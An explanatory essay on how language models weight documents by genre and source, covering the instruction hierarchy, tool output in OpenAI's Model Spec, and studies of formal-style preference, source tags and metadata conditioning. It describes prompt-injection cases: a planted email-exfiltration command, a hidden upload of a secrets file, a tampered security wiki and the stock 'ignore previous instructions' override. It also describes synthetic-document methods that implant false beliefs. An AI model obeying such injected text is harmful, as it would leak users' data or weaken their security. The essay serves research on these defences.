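# How language models learn which kinds of document carry authority

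## What it means for a kind of document to carry authority

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People use language models to answer questions from documents and, as coding agents, to change software by opening files and running commands. In both uses, the model takes in text by many writers and gives some of it more weight than the rest. Researchers have studied this weighting mostly with newspapers, named sources, the labeled parts of a conversation and the files of software projects. They have studied it much less with licenses, policy pages or docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers write inside code.

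Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to add a feature to a project, and the sentence "Run the setup script before changing anything" appears in three of the project's files. One is the README, which introduces the project to newcomers and explains how to install it. The others are a source file, where the sentence is a comment, and a data table, where it is in a column of customer remarks. A sensible human colleague would probably run the script because of the README, hesitate over the comment, and read the table entry as something a customer once wrote. If a model also acts only on the README, the wording can't be the reason, because it is the same in all three files. The reason might be the file's form or name, its place in the project, the way the software passed it to the model, or its relevance to the task. A genre is a kind of document that readers can recognize by its form, such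 as a README, a license or a news report.

### Believing a text and obeying it

A text has epistemic authority to the extent that readers believe it, and practical authority to the extent that they obey it. Texts often have one kind without the other. Most readers believe an encyclopedia article about aspirin, but the article contains no instructions for them to follow. The line "timeout = 30" in a configuration file makes no claim that could be true or false, but the program that loads it stops waiting after thirty seconds. For a language model, "believe" and "obey" describe behavior. The model believes a text when it repeats the text's claims as true or reasons from them, and obeys a text when it follows the text's instructions.

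Project documents tend to mix rules with descriptions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, contrast "Run the tests before you commit", which is a rule, with "We use print for progress messages", which describes the code, so an agent can check it. In practice, developers phrase the description as a command too ("Use print() for progress messages"). When the team later switches to another method, the command stays the same but the description behind it is now false. An agent that keeps obeying the command is making a factual mistake, although it appears to be just following an instruction.

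### How a model comes to rank its inputs

Pretraining is the first stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a very large body of text. Hardly any of that text is labeled for reliability. The model receives both hoaxes and court judgments as strings of tokens, and training rewards it for predicting either accurately. It can only learn indirectly which of them deserves belief, for instance because other documents agree with court judgments more often. A genre prior is a tendency, learned in this way, to believe or obey a text because of the kind of document it appears to be. A base model is one that has only gone through pretraining. It continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

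Models learn which text carries authority during post-training, when developers teach them to follow instructions, refuse some requests and rank their inputs. Developers format the input as a conversation and label each part with a role that records where the text came from. The system role holds standing rules from the company behind the model or the application. The user role holds what the person types. The assistant role holds the model's replies, and the reasoning role holds its working before a reply. The tool role holds everything that outside programs return, including web pages and the contents of opened files. However, Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that all the parts are joined into one sequence of tokens, and that models cannot reliably tell how important an instruction is from where it came from.

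The instruction hierarchy is a ranking of roles that a model is trained to follow when instructions conflict. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges, regardless of its source. They ranked system messages first, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respect that order. The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are consistent with higher-ranked ones. For example, if the system message sets up a car sales assistant, the model should comply when a user asks for answers in Spanish, but not when a user tells it to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for one dollar.

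Wallace and colleagues went further with tool output. In that first version, they assumed that any instruction encountered during browsing or tool use conflicts with the user's wishes, and they trained the model to answer as if the instruction were absent. In one of their examples, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won their basketball game. One search result gives the score, 121 to 105, and another contains a command to email the user's conversation history to an outsider. The model should report the score and ignore the command. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that tool outputs "should inform but not command." Tool output therefore keeps its epistemic authority but loses its practical authority. The hierarchy doesn't specify how much the model should believe tool output, so a model could follow the hierarchy perfectly and still repeat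 a wrong score from a search result.

### Prompt injection and how researchers score it

The command in the basketball example is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text a model reads so that the model serves the attacker instead of the user. Wallace and colleagues call an injection indirect when a third party plants it, say in a web page or an email, and direct when the application's own user types it. Genre matters most for indirect injection because the attacker chooses which document to plant the command in. A command is more likely to work in a README that agents obey than in a table they ignore.

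Researchers score these attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instructions. Ye and colleagues, for example, had an agent with access to a local file of secrets summarize a web page. They hid a fake user command in the page to send the file to a remote server, and counted a success whenever the agent uploaded it. Over 100 attacks, the rate was between 0 and 2 percent for every model they tested except gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, which reached 26 percent.

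An attack success rate describes a model under a particular set of attacks, and it can change a great deal when the attacks do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests can no longer register much improvement. Yet Ye and colleagues, citing work from 2025, note that human attackers routinely reached 100 percent success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Those were older models, but a low rate on a fixed test still may not hold against a determined person. The rate also measures only whether a model obeys. An experimenter who wants to know whether a model believes a planted falsehood has to measure something else, such as how often its answers repeat the falsehood.

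### Tool output in OpenAI's Model Spec

A blanket rule against following instructions in tool output is too broad. When an agent opens a README, a source file or a data table, the contents arrive in the tool role, which ranks lowest in authority. But a programmer who asks the agent to add a feature still wants it to follow the build steps in the README.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, lists tool messages, quoted text and file attachments under the heading "No Authority". The model should treat any instructions in them as information. Higher-ranking instructions can give them authority, however, and a user can do this without mentioning it. For example, if a user asks the model to implement a feature, it should act in line with README and AGENTS files and relevant code comments. (AGENTS.md is an instruction file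 that coding agents load as guidance at the start of a session. Anthropic's agent Claude Code uses one named CLAUDE.md.) The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and carry little risk, and ask first when an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects. Otherwise it should go by its best guess and state the assumption.

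Genre is mixed with other cues in these judgments. According to OpenAI, the model can usually trust an AGENTS.md file committed to the project it is working on more than a file called stuff.txt in the user's downloads, and it should not trust a random web page at all. The two files differ in location and history as well as name. Someone with write access to the project put AGENTS.md there, while stuff.txt could have come from anywhere. A model that follows AGENTS.md and ignores stuff.txt may be responding to any of these differences.

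The document also gives an example involving something close to a policy page. A user tells the model to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, where an attacker has added steps that disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask for confirmation, even though the user explicitly delegated authority to that page.

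OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026, and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Its hierarchy, which it calls the chain of command, appears to have survived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The duty to control and communicate side effects, which is relevant to agents, used to be a root-level rule, which no message can override, and is now a user-level rule, which a user can override. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also reports a new section on how models should handle memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. In both editions OpenAI describes intended behavior, and it acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it.

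### Why deference to genre is often useful

Readers can't check every sentence, but a document's form gives them quick evidence about who wrote it and how carefully. For example, more people have usually reviewed a laboratory manual than a forum post. Genre also helps readers tell whom an instruction addresses. The steps in a README are for whoever works on the project, while an order in a novel is for another character.

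An agent that couldn't tell which kinds of document carry authority would have to query every instruction, obey every one, or obey none. Wallace and colleagues rejected the last option because a model that never followed instructions in lower-ranked inputs would be safe from prompt injection but much worse at following instructions in general. Xu and Wu make a similar point about instruction files: a team's conventions can take effect because the files are delivered as instructions. Relying on a document's form is risky because attackers can copy it. Writing something that looks like a README takes no special access and very little skill.

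### Four possible causes

A model might act on the README and not on the data table for any of four reasons, and more than one may apply to the same model.

A language model may have learned from patterns in pretraining text which kinds of document contain instructions to follow. Tutorials and terminal logs often show someone running the commands in a README, while few documents show anyone following an instruction in a table of customer remarks. A model could learn this pattern just by getting better at prediction, in which case the base model should already have some trace of the preference.

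Post-training is another candidate. *The Instruction Hierarchy* describes training models deliberately to rank roles. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds models, argues that further training on ordinary chat logs and records of agents at work also strengthens this ranking, even when nobody intends it to, because the model in them nearly always does what the system message requires. Extending this argument from roles to genres requires assuming that the coding tasks in post-training also reward agents for following READMEs, which is plausible.

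A document's authority may also depend on delivery, meaning what the agent software does with a file before the model receives it. Xu and Wu describe how Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md into a user message directly after the system prompt, with a preamble instructing the model to follow the contents exactly, while the project's code reaches the model only as tool output. They built projects in which the instruction file and the existing code followed different conventions, and 90.1 percent of the choices made by two coding agents matched the file. Xu and Wu attribute this to the file and the code arriving in different roles, combined with training that ranks those roles. Their explanation is reasonable, but they never moved the file's text into tool output to see whether the agents would stop following it. The file's familiar name and imperative wording could also have contributed.

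Relevance to the task, rather than authority, might explain the same behavior. An agent that has to build something can use build steps but not customer remarks. If the agent is instead told to work through a spreadsheet of pending chores, the preference may reverse, because it should now act on the cells and treat the README as background. An experimenter who compares a README full of setup commands with a table of unrelated figures has therefore varied both relevance and genre, and cannot tell which one affected the model.

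## Why models come to prefer formal writing when documents disagree

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models contradictory versions of short biographies, written in the style of newspapers, scientific reports, novels and social media posts, and checked which version the models learned. The versions contained the same kind of fact, which kept relevance out of the comparison. The model they studied most tended to learn the more formal version, though by a modest margin. The biographies contain claims but no instructions, so the results concern only epistemic authority.

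### Contradictory biographies of invented people

Li and colleagues invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birth place, a university, a major and an employer. They then gave each person a second set of details that contradicted the first on all five attributes, and put one set into biographies in style A and the other into biographies in style B. In the newspaper version, for example, Olivia Hamilton comes from Nanjing and was born in 2012. In the novel version, which opens with "Once upon a time", she was born in Paris in 1803. They used invented people because a model's existing knowledge of real ones would affect which version it accepted.

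The researchers wrote 50 templates for each style with GPT-4's help. They put each version of a person's details into five of them, so the model read the same number of biographies supporting each version.

They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion parameters, on these biographies. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. The objective was the same as in pretraining, and the model went through the data five times. Nothing in the data marked either style as correct.

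To find out which version the model had learned, Li and colleagues compared pairs of short sentences, such as "Olivia Hamilton was born at Nanjing" and the same sentence with Paris. They calculated the probability that the model assigned to each, and defined a preference score:

$$Pr(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(p_\theta(s_A) > p_\theta(s_B)\big)$$

Here *s*<sub>A</sub> is the sentence that matches the style A biographies, *s*<sub>B</sub> is the one that matches the style B biographies, *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the model's probability for a sentence, and *N* is the number of pairs. The term inside the sum is one when *s*<sub>A</sub> is more probable and zero otherwise, so the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model favors style A. If style made no difference, the score would be 50 percent. A sentence that is slightly more probable than the other counts as much as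 one that is a thousand times more probable.

### How strong the preference is

The table gives the scores for LLaMA-2-7B in percent. Each is for the first style over the second.

| Comparison | Average | Birth date | Birth place | University | Major | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers over novels | 63.9 | 80.1 | 58.2 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 55.0 |
| Newspapers over social media | 60.7 | 77.6 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 53.7 | 52.5 |
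| Newspapers over scientific reports | 50.3 | 48.3 | 49.1 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 50.3 |
| Scientific reports over novels | 61.8 | 75.5 | 53.4 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 60.2 |
| Scientific reports over social media | 59.1 | 76.0 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 55.8 | 54.3 |
| Social media over novels | 50.2 | 52.9 | 51.4 | 46.2 | 54.7 | 45.8 |
| Good over poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 48.1 | 54.0 |

Of the four styles, newspapers and scientific reports both beat novels and social media, while the scores within each pair are almost exactly even. Li and colleagues also tested ten styles at once, each with its own version of the facts, and the more formal ones (textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia) again did better.

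Birth dates account for much of the effect. Newspapers beat novels on 80.1 percent of birth dates but only 55.0 percent of companies. Excluding birth dates lowers the average for newspapers from 63.9 to 59.9 percent against novels and from 60.7 to 56.5 percent against social media. If each of the 1,000 people supplied one comparison per attribute, chance could move an attribute's score by about three points either way, so a score like 52.5 percent is hard to distinguish from no preference.

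The plain test sentences might have favored newspapers because they read more like newspaper prose than like a novel. To check this, Li and colleagues rewrote them in the style of a novel, so that a birthday fell "on the unforgettable day of" a given date. The average preference for newspapers over novels hardly changed, going from 63.9 to 64.8 percent, and the researchers concluded that the style of the test sentence has no significant effect. That holds for the average, but the birth date score dropped from 80.1 to 57.0, and the score for majors rose from 63.7 to 83.5. The score for a single attribute depends heavily on the sentence used to test it, so the first table is not evidence that models' preference for newspapers is especially strong for dates.

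The preference also varies between models. Pythia-6.9B favored newspapers over social media in 77.3 percent of pairs, compared with 60.7 percent for LLaMA-2-7B, but it had the weakest preference for good spelling, at 53.3 percent. Two Chinese models tested on translated biographies, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Baichuan-7B, favored newspapers in 57.2 and 60.1 percent of pairs, respectively, and good spelling in 58.8 percent each. Pythia's results don't fit the idea that both preferences come from a single preference for careful writing, because a model with a strong preference for newspapers should then also have a strong one for good spelling.

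Within the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers grew with model size. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and it is unclear whether the trend continues in much larger ones. Because the Pythia models are base models, post-training can't explain their preference, which leaves pretraining and the fine-tuning experiment itself as possible causes.

### Trust or ease of learning

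A model might favor facts from newspapers because newspaper prose makes them easier to learn, even if it doesn't treat newspapers as more credible. Li and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2 on one style at a time, with no contradictions, and gave it multiple-choice questions after each pass. It learned faster and ended up more accurate when trained on newspapers or scientific reports. They treat this as a second sign of the same preference, but it could equally explain why the model favors these styles when documents disagree. A novel's flourishes may obscure the facts, and the model would then favor the version it had learned better.

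Form also affects learning when documents don't disagree. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) described invented events in news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, and in structured outlines that listed the people, places and other details of each event. Models trained on the outlines improved less at answering questions about the events than models trained on the more varied documents, even though the outlines stated the facts most directly. The documents didn't contradict each other, so the difference didn't come from how the models resolve conflicts between texts.

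Ease of learning probably doesn't fully explain the biography results. Li and colleagues cancelled and even reversed the preference for newspapers over novels by changing which style agreed with the rest of the training data, and a novel's prose is no easier to learn from when other documents support it.

### Agreement with other documents

Li and colleagues explain this preference with their consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns which features are associated with a text agreeing with others, and when two texts conflict, it favors the one with those features.

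A preference for formal writing could help a model predict the next token. If a newspaper reports that a bridge opened in May, other documents will probably give the same date, and a model that has stored it will predict those documents better. The date of a wedding in a novel is unlikely to appear anywhere else. A model that stores facts more readily from newspaper prose would therefore make better predictions over the whole body of text, even without any idea of truth or of what a journalist does. If this hypothesis is right, the model learns a genre prior, which is a tendency to store facts more readily from some kinds of writing than from others.

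The models had already been trained on a great deal of newspaper writing and fiction before the experiment, so a preference for newspapers over novels could have come from that earlier training. To rule this out, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 make up two groups of newspaper names and began each biography with "According to" and one of the names. Any preference between the groups would have to come from the new training data.

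They divided the invented people into two sets. The first set gave the model evidence about which newspapers agreed with other documents. For example, a newspaper from group A might give a woman's birthplace as Toronto, while one from group B gives it as Tokyo. At a support ratio of 9:1, the training data would also include ten biographies of her that name no source, nine giving Toronto and one giving Tokyo. The model could learn her birthplace just by following the majority, since ten of the twelve biographies give Toronto. But the same pattern holds for everyone in the first set, so the model could also learn that group A newspapers tend to agree with other documents.

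The second set tested whether the model had learned this. Each person in it had only two biographies, one from a group A newspaper and one from a group B newspaper, and the two contradicted each other. Neither version had more support, so if the model favored group A's, it had to be applying what it had learned from the first set.

When support in the first set was even, at 5:5, the model's preference score for the second set stayed near 50 percent. The score rose for all five attributes as the balance moved toward group A. At 9:1, the score rose until about the tenth pass through the data and then leveled off, so the model needed a good deal of repetition to form the preference.

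A model could do all this by memorizing two lists of names. In a harder version, every biography cited a volume of the same publication, Global News. Volumes numbered below 1,000 marked group A, and those above 1,000 marked group B. To use this cue, the model had to learn that volumes 212 and 845 belong to the same group and volume 1,300 to the other. It developed a preference here too. Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) report a related effect with random strings as markers of useful text in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. If models can learn such abstract cues, they can plausibly also learn to use a style of writing, which no single word identifies.

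The position of the cue mattered. Li and colleagues trained another model on the same biographies with the newspaper's name at the end, and compared the two models' internal representations of the texts. The model trained with the name at the start represented biographies from the same group of newspapers similarly, while the other did not distinguish between the groups. This makes sense because a language model predicts text from left to right, so a name at the end cannot help it predict the facts that came before. By the same logic, a title or header could influence what a model learns from a document more than a footer could.

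### Whether pretraining works the same way

These experiments show that a model can learn to prefer one kind of source when it agrees more often with other documents, but not that the model's existing preference for newspapers arose that way. Li and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models, and they acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a controlled experiment at the pretraining stage. They also didn't measure how often newspapers and novels in real pretraining data agree with other documents. Newspapers very likely agree more, but the size of the difference could matter a lot, since patterns of agreement on the web are much less clear-cut than a 9:1 ratio.

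In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters from scratch, most of them on a single genre of web text, such as news, opinion, instructions or discussion forums. The news model did surprisingly badly on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, while the opinion model came fourth among the single-genre models. These results show what models learn from each genre, but not which genre they favor when documents disagree, because a model trained only on news has no other genre to weigh it against.

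In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on math problems that appeared with both a correct and an incorrect worked solution, in the same format. In one condition, all incorrect solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. When correct and false solutions were equally common, the models gave the correct one about half of the probability, between 46.7 and 49.3 percent in comparisons of equal length. When 60 percent of the solutions were false, the models preferred the false version in 72 percent of pairs, and at 80 percent false they preferred it in 90 percent. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication, where the models still slightly favored the correct answer when both were equally common.

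The models gave less probability to random errors than to consistent ones. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0 percent of the probability. Both results fit Li and colleagues' hypothesis in that the models favored frequent and predictable answers, whether or not they were true. Neither result tests the hypothesis's claim about style, because every solution had the same format.

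Krestnikov also shows how comparing pairs can exaggerate a preference. If half the answers in the training data are correct and the other half are spread evenly over ten errors, a model that merely reproduces those frequencies gives the correct answer 50 percent of the probability and each error 5 percent. The correct answer wins every pair, although the model doesn't prefer correct answers to errors as a group. In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct solution won 87.4 percent of pairs, which greatly exaggerates the preference shown by its 59.0 percent share. Li and colleagues' main scores avoid this problem because each style supplies exactly one version of every fact.

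When a model already knows the answer, its earlier training adds support for that answer. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on text containing 52 well-established facts and false alternatives to them. When the false version made up half of the new text, the models gave it in only 27 to 33 percent of their answers. They gave it in 5 to 9 percent of answers when it made up 10 percent of the text, and in over 55 percent when it made up 90 percent or more. The new text imitated news, encyclopedias, academic writing, forums and social media, but the researchers mixed these styles without comparing them.

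### Apparent credibility when the documents agree

The strongest evidence against a large role for credibility comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a much larger model that had already gone through post-training, on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F. The documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then rewrote the documents to replace all the invented people and institutions with well-known real ones, replace them with believable fictional ones, or remove them. None of these changes noticeably affected how far the model adopted the claim.

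Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests. This looks a little like the preference for formal writing that Li and colleagues found, but the rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Making the documents consistent with the same underlying story and having them state the false claim more directly did much more to increase belief.

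The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, which went against what the model had already learned. Li and colleagues used two competing versions in equal numbers, so even a weak preference could decide the outcome. Slocum and colleagues also varied the speaker more than the writing style. On this reading, formality matters mostly when the documents are evenly split, and has little effect when 40,000 of them agree. These experiments did not test that directly, and the differences in model size and post-training might also matter.

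Invented people may also make conflicts look simpler than they usually are. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, used Li and colleagues' method to write contradictory biographies, continued the pretraining of four models on them, and looked for the layer in each model where the contradiction took effect. In GPT-2 XL, confidence in the answer rose at the same pace until layer 40 of 48, whether or not the model had been trained on the contradictions. After that, confidence fell in the model trained on them. In the other three models, the conflict also appeared only in the final layers.

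The researchers then copied internal values from the model without contradictions into the one with them, to see whether its answer would change. At layer 44 of GPT-2 XL, the answer changed in 21.4 percent of cases for the invented people, but in only 9.4 percent for real-world subjects. Pham and colleagues found no component that settled conflicts in general, and suggest that separate circuits may store the competing facts. They didn't vary the style of the biographies, so their results don't show where in the model a preference for formal writing is located. But the results give a reason to expect that a preference measured on 1,000 invented people could be weaker, or at least messier, for subjects a model already knows.

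Licenses, configuration files and docstrings differ even more from the biographies, and none of these experiments compared them with other genres. Formality would be a poor guide to how a model treats them. A docstring can be terse and ungrammatical and still describe its function correctly, because the programmer who wrote it also wrote the code. The consistency hypothesis predicts that a model will learn to rely on docstrings to the extent that they matched the surrounding code in its pretraining data. The prediction is less clear for configuration files, since their settings contain no claims that other documents could confirm.

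## How models learn from source labels and web addresses

A formal style is only indirect evidence of where a text came from, while a label at the top of a document, such as a web address, identifies the source directly. Li and colleagues used invented newspaper names as labels, and the models learned to favor the names whose texts agreed more often with other documents. Other researchers have labeled definitions, biographies and ordinary web pages, sometimes at the scale of real pretraining. Their results mostly concern what a model stores and treats as true, and show very little about which instructions it follows.

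### Random tags that predict reliability

Krasheninnikov and colleagues study an effect they call implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because ordinary training produces it without any method designed to do so. Their motivating example is that Wikipedia articles help a model predict other text more than posts on the anonymous message board 4chan do, so a model might learn to absorb more from text that appears to come from Wikipedia.

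The researchers used random six-character strings as tags instead of real sources, so that the model would have no prior knowledge of the tags. They also gave famous people random aliases and wrote definitions consisting of a tag, an alias and a name. Suppose the reliable tag is "qorvex" and the unreliable one is "blimta". In stage one, the model trains on the definition "qorvex zub Cleopatra" and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about zub. The answer to a question about what zub did is "queen", which fits the definition. The model also trains on "blimta dak Socrates", but the answers about dak don't fit Socrates. They might place dak in the United Kingdom, for instance.

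In stage two, the model trains only on new definitions, such as "qorvex mip Marie Curie" and "blimta tov Charles Darwin". This stage has no questions about mip or tov, so the model gets no evidence about whether either definition is right, and treating the tags "qorvex" and "blimta" differently doesn't help it predict the text. The researchers then ask what mip did, or when tov died. A model that has absorbed both definitions will answer "scientist" and "19th century". The model answered questions better when the person's definition carried the reliable tag.

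Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran their main experiment on Pythia 2.8B, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters. The data covered 4,000 people, with six questions about each on topics such as occupation, nationality and date of birth. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds, each with new tags and aliases and a new division of the people into groups. They describe the difference between the tags as small but significant. It was larger when they asked the model directly for the person's name ("What is the name of mip?").

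The size of the effect depended on how well the tag predicted reliability in stage one. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition agreed with the answers. As the tags became more predictive, the model favored definitions with the reliable tag more strongly. At 95 percent, it absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones. A model could therefore learn an occasional falsehood from a usually reliable source, even when other training data contradicts it.

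Larger Pythia models showed a stronger effect, which first became noticeable at one billion parameters. This may be partly because larger models have learned more facts. A model can't detect that a definition is wrong unless it has learned, for example, that Socrates didn't live in the United Kingdom. The effect doesn't require pretraining on language, however. The researchers found a weak version in a tiny model that they trained from scratch on number puzzles, and another version in an image classifier.

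In stage two, some definitions carried a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for names, the model did better on these definitions than on those tagged "qorvex", even though a model that had learned to trust "qorvex" should learn more from it than from an unknown tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure why. When they trained on the data from both stages at once, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag. It is therefore unclear how much stage one teaches a model to trust the reliable tag and how much it teaches the model to discount the unreliable one.

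### Two explanations for the effect

The gradient alignment hypothesis concerns how training changes the model. For each training example, the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. If a definition and the questions about its alias have gradients that point the same way, learning the definition also improves the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that stage one leaves the model in a state where this holds more for definitions with the reliable tag. They measured the average alignment as

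$$A = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}\cos(d_i,\ q_{ij})$$

where *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the gradient for definition *i*, *q*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the gradient for the *j*th question about the same alias, *n* is the number of definitions and *k* is the number of questions for each. The cosine is one when two gradients point in the same direction and zero when they are unrelated. Alignment was indeed higher for the reliable tag, on definitions that the model had not yet trained on. What causes the alignment is less certain. A known side effect of training on small batches of examples is to favor aligned gradients, and the effect of the tags did fade as the batches grew. But the model also got worse at everything else with large batches, so this evidence is weak.

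According to the selective retrieval hypothesis, the model stores definitions with the two tags in slightly different places and learns to retrieve mainly from the place that held useful ones. The researchers tested this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect what information they hold. While the model was answering a question about an alias, the probe could not identify which tag the alias's definition had carried. It could identify the tag when the definition put the alias first, so the method can work. In the standard setup, the model probably doesn't answer by recalling the tag and assessing its reliability. The tag seems to matter earlier, when the model learns the definition. The two hypotheses are compatible because one concerns why training produces the effect and the other concerns how the model represents it.

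*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the same behavior as a form of inference, in which the model forms a hypothesis about how reliable a source is because that hypothesis would explain the rest of its training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss a similar interpretation, in which the tags come to mean "this is true" and "this is false". They find it insightful but doubt that anyone could have used it to predict their results.

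Models often learn from text that a label plainly calls false. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped stage one and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested on names, but not when tested on attributes such as a person's country. Slocum and colleagues added a prefix to each of their synthetic documents saying it was inserted into training data to make models believe something false. Models easily recognized this warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Training on the documents still shifted their beliefs, and the warning weakened the effect only for the most egregious claims. Nothing else in that training data rewarded the model for heeding the warning, whereas the tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main experiment predicted which definitions would help with the questions.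 This difference may matter more than a label's plain-English meaning.

### A marker that separates useful text from junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a source marker can help a model store knowledge. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of knowledge each model stored per parameter. Without junk data in the training set, a GPT-2 model stored about one bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training, and about two bits when each fact appeared 1,000 times.

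The next experiment added seven tokens of junk for every useful token. The junk was also biographies, but of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so the model rarely met the same person twice. The useful biographies described a much smaller group, and each of their facts still appeared 100 times. The model stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. Repeating the useful facts more often helped slowly, and even at 1,000 appearances per fact, the model stored 1.3 times less than it had from 100 appearances without junk.

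Adding one special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold loss, so the model stored about half as much as it would have without any junk. With the token and 300 appearances of each fact, it stored as much as it did from 100 appearances without junk. The model received no explanation of what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model can learn for itself which sources are rich in knowledge, and they suggest putting a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the start of every training document.

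However, "useful" in this experiment means repeated. The junk was no less true than the other biographies, didn't contradict them, and had the same form. When the junk instead described the same 1,000 people repeatedly, it did no harm. The marker evidently helped the model concentrate on facts that would be repeated. On the real web, a repeated claim is more likely to be true than one that isn't repeated, but popular myths are repeated too.

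### Web addresses in realistic pretraining

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested the suggestion on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90 percent of training, they put each page's domain name above its text. For the last 10 percent they left it out, so that the model would also work on text without a label. They call the method MeCo, for metadata conditioning then cooldown, where metadata is information about a document, such as its source or topic. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with MeCo averaged 56.7 percent on ten standard tests after 160 billion tokens. A conventionally trained model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so MeCo used 33 percent less data. The gains also appeared on two other collections of web text and in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, although Gao and colleagues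 had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

These gains may not come from trust in good sources. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7. The gains therefore didn't depend on what the names meant, although the model could still have learned each string's record, as Pythia did with the random tags. When they replaced the domain names with short topics written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", the average was 56.6. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful groups of documents, or may organize what it learns better when related documents share a label. Because a topic reveals much less about reliability than a source does, the result with topics makes the second explanation at least as plausible as the first.

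Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of label. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and labeled 90 percent of the pages throughout training. Depending on the model, the label was the page's full web address, a score for its educational quality, or its topic along with a format such as "Knowledge Article" or "Personal Blog". The format label is the closest these studies come to labeling genre directly.

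Only the web address sped up training. With it, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match the nine-test average that a conventional model reached with 100 billion. The quality score and the topic and format labels made no clear difference, and adding either to the web address canceled its benefit. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the gain from MeCo. Their version scored 46.7 percent, the same as conventional training. They suggest that differences in the data, the models and the testing software could be responsible.

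Even the benefit of web addresses depended on the test prompts. It appeared when each prompt included five worked examples (47.8 percent against 46.7), but almost vanished when the prompts had none (46.9 against 46.7). Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, had found a similar pattern in artificial languages. They generated text from rules at five levels, with two possible sets of rules at each level, and gave some models labels that revealed which sets were in use. The labels helped when a prompt was long enough for the model to work out the rules from the text, but could hurt performance when it was short. One likely reason is that a model trained with a label above every document gets less practice at recognizing the source from the text alone.

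### Finer labels

The negative result for quality and format depended on how coarse the labels were. The quality score had only three levels, and topic and format had 24 categories each. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) kept the same setup but added a two-digit quality score, and topic and format labels that another model wrote freely for each page. The table gives average scores on the nine tests, with five worked examples per prompt.

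| Label before each document | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, written freely | 47.3 |
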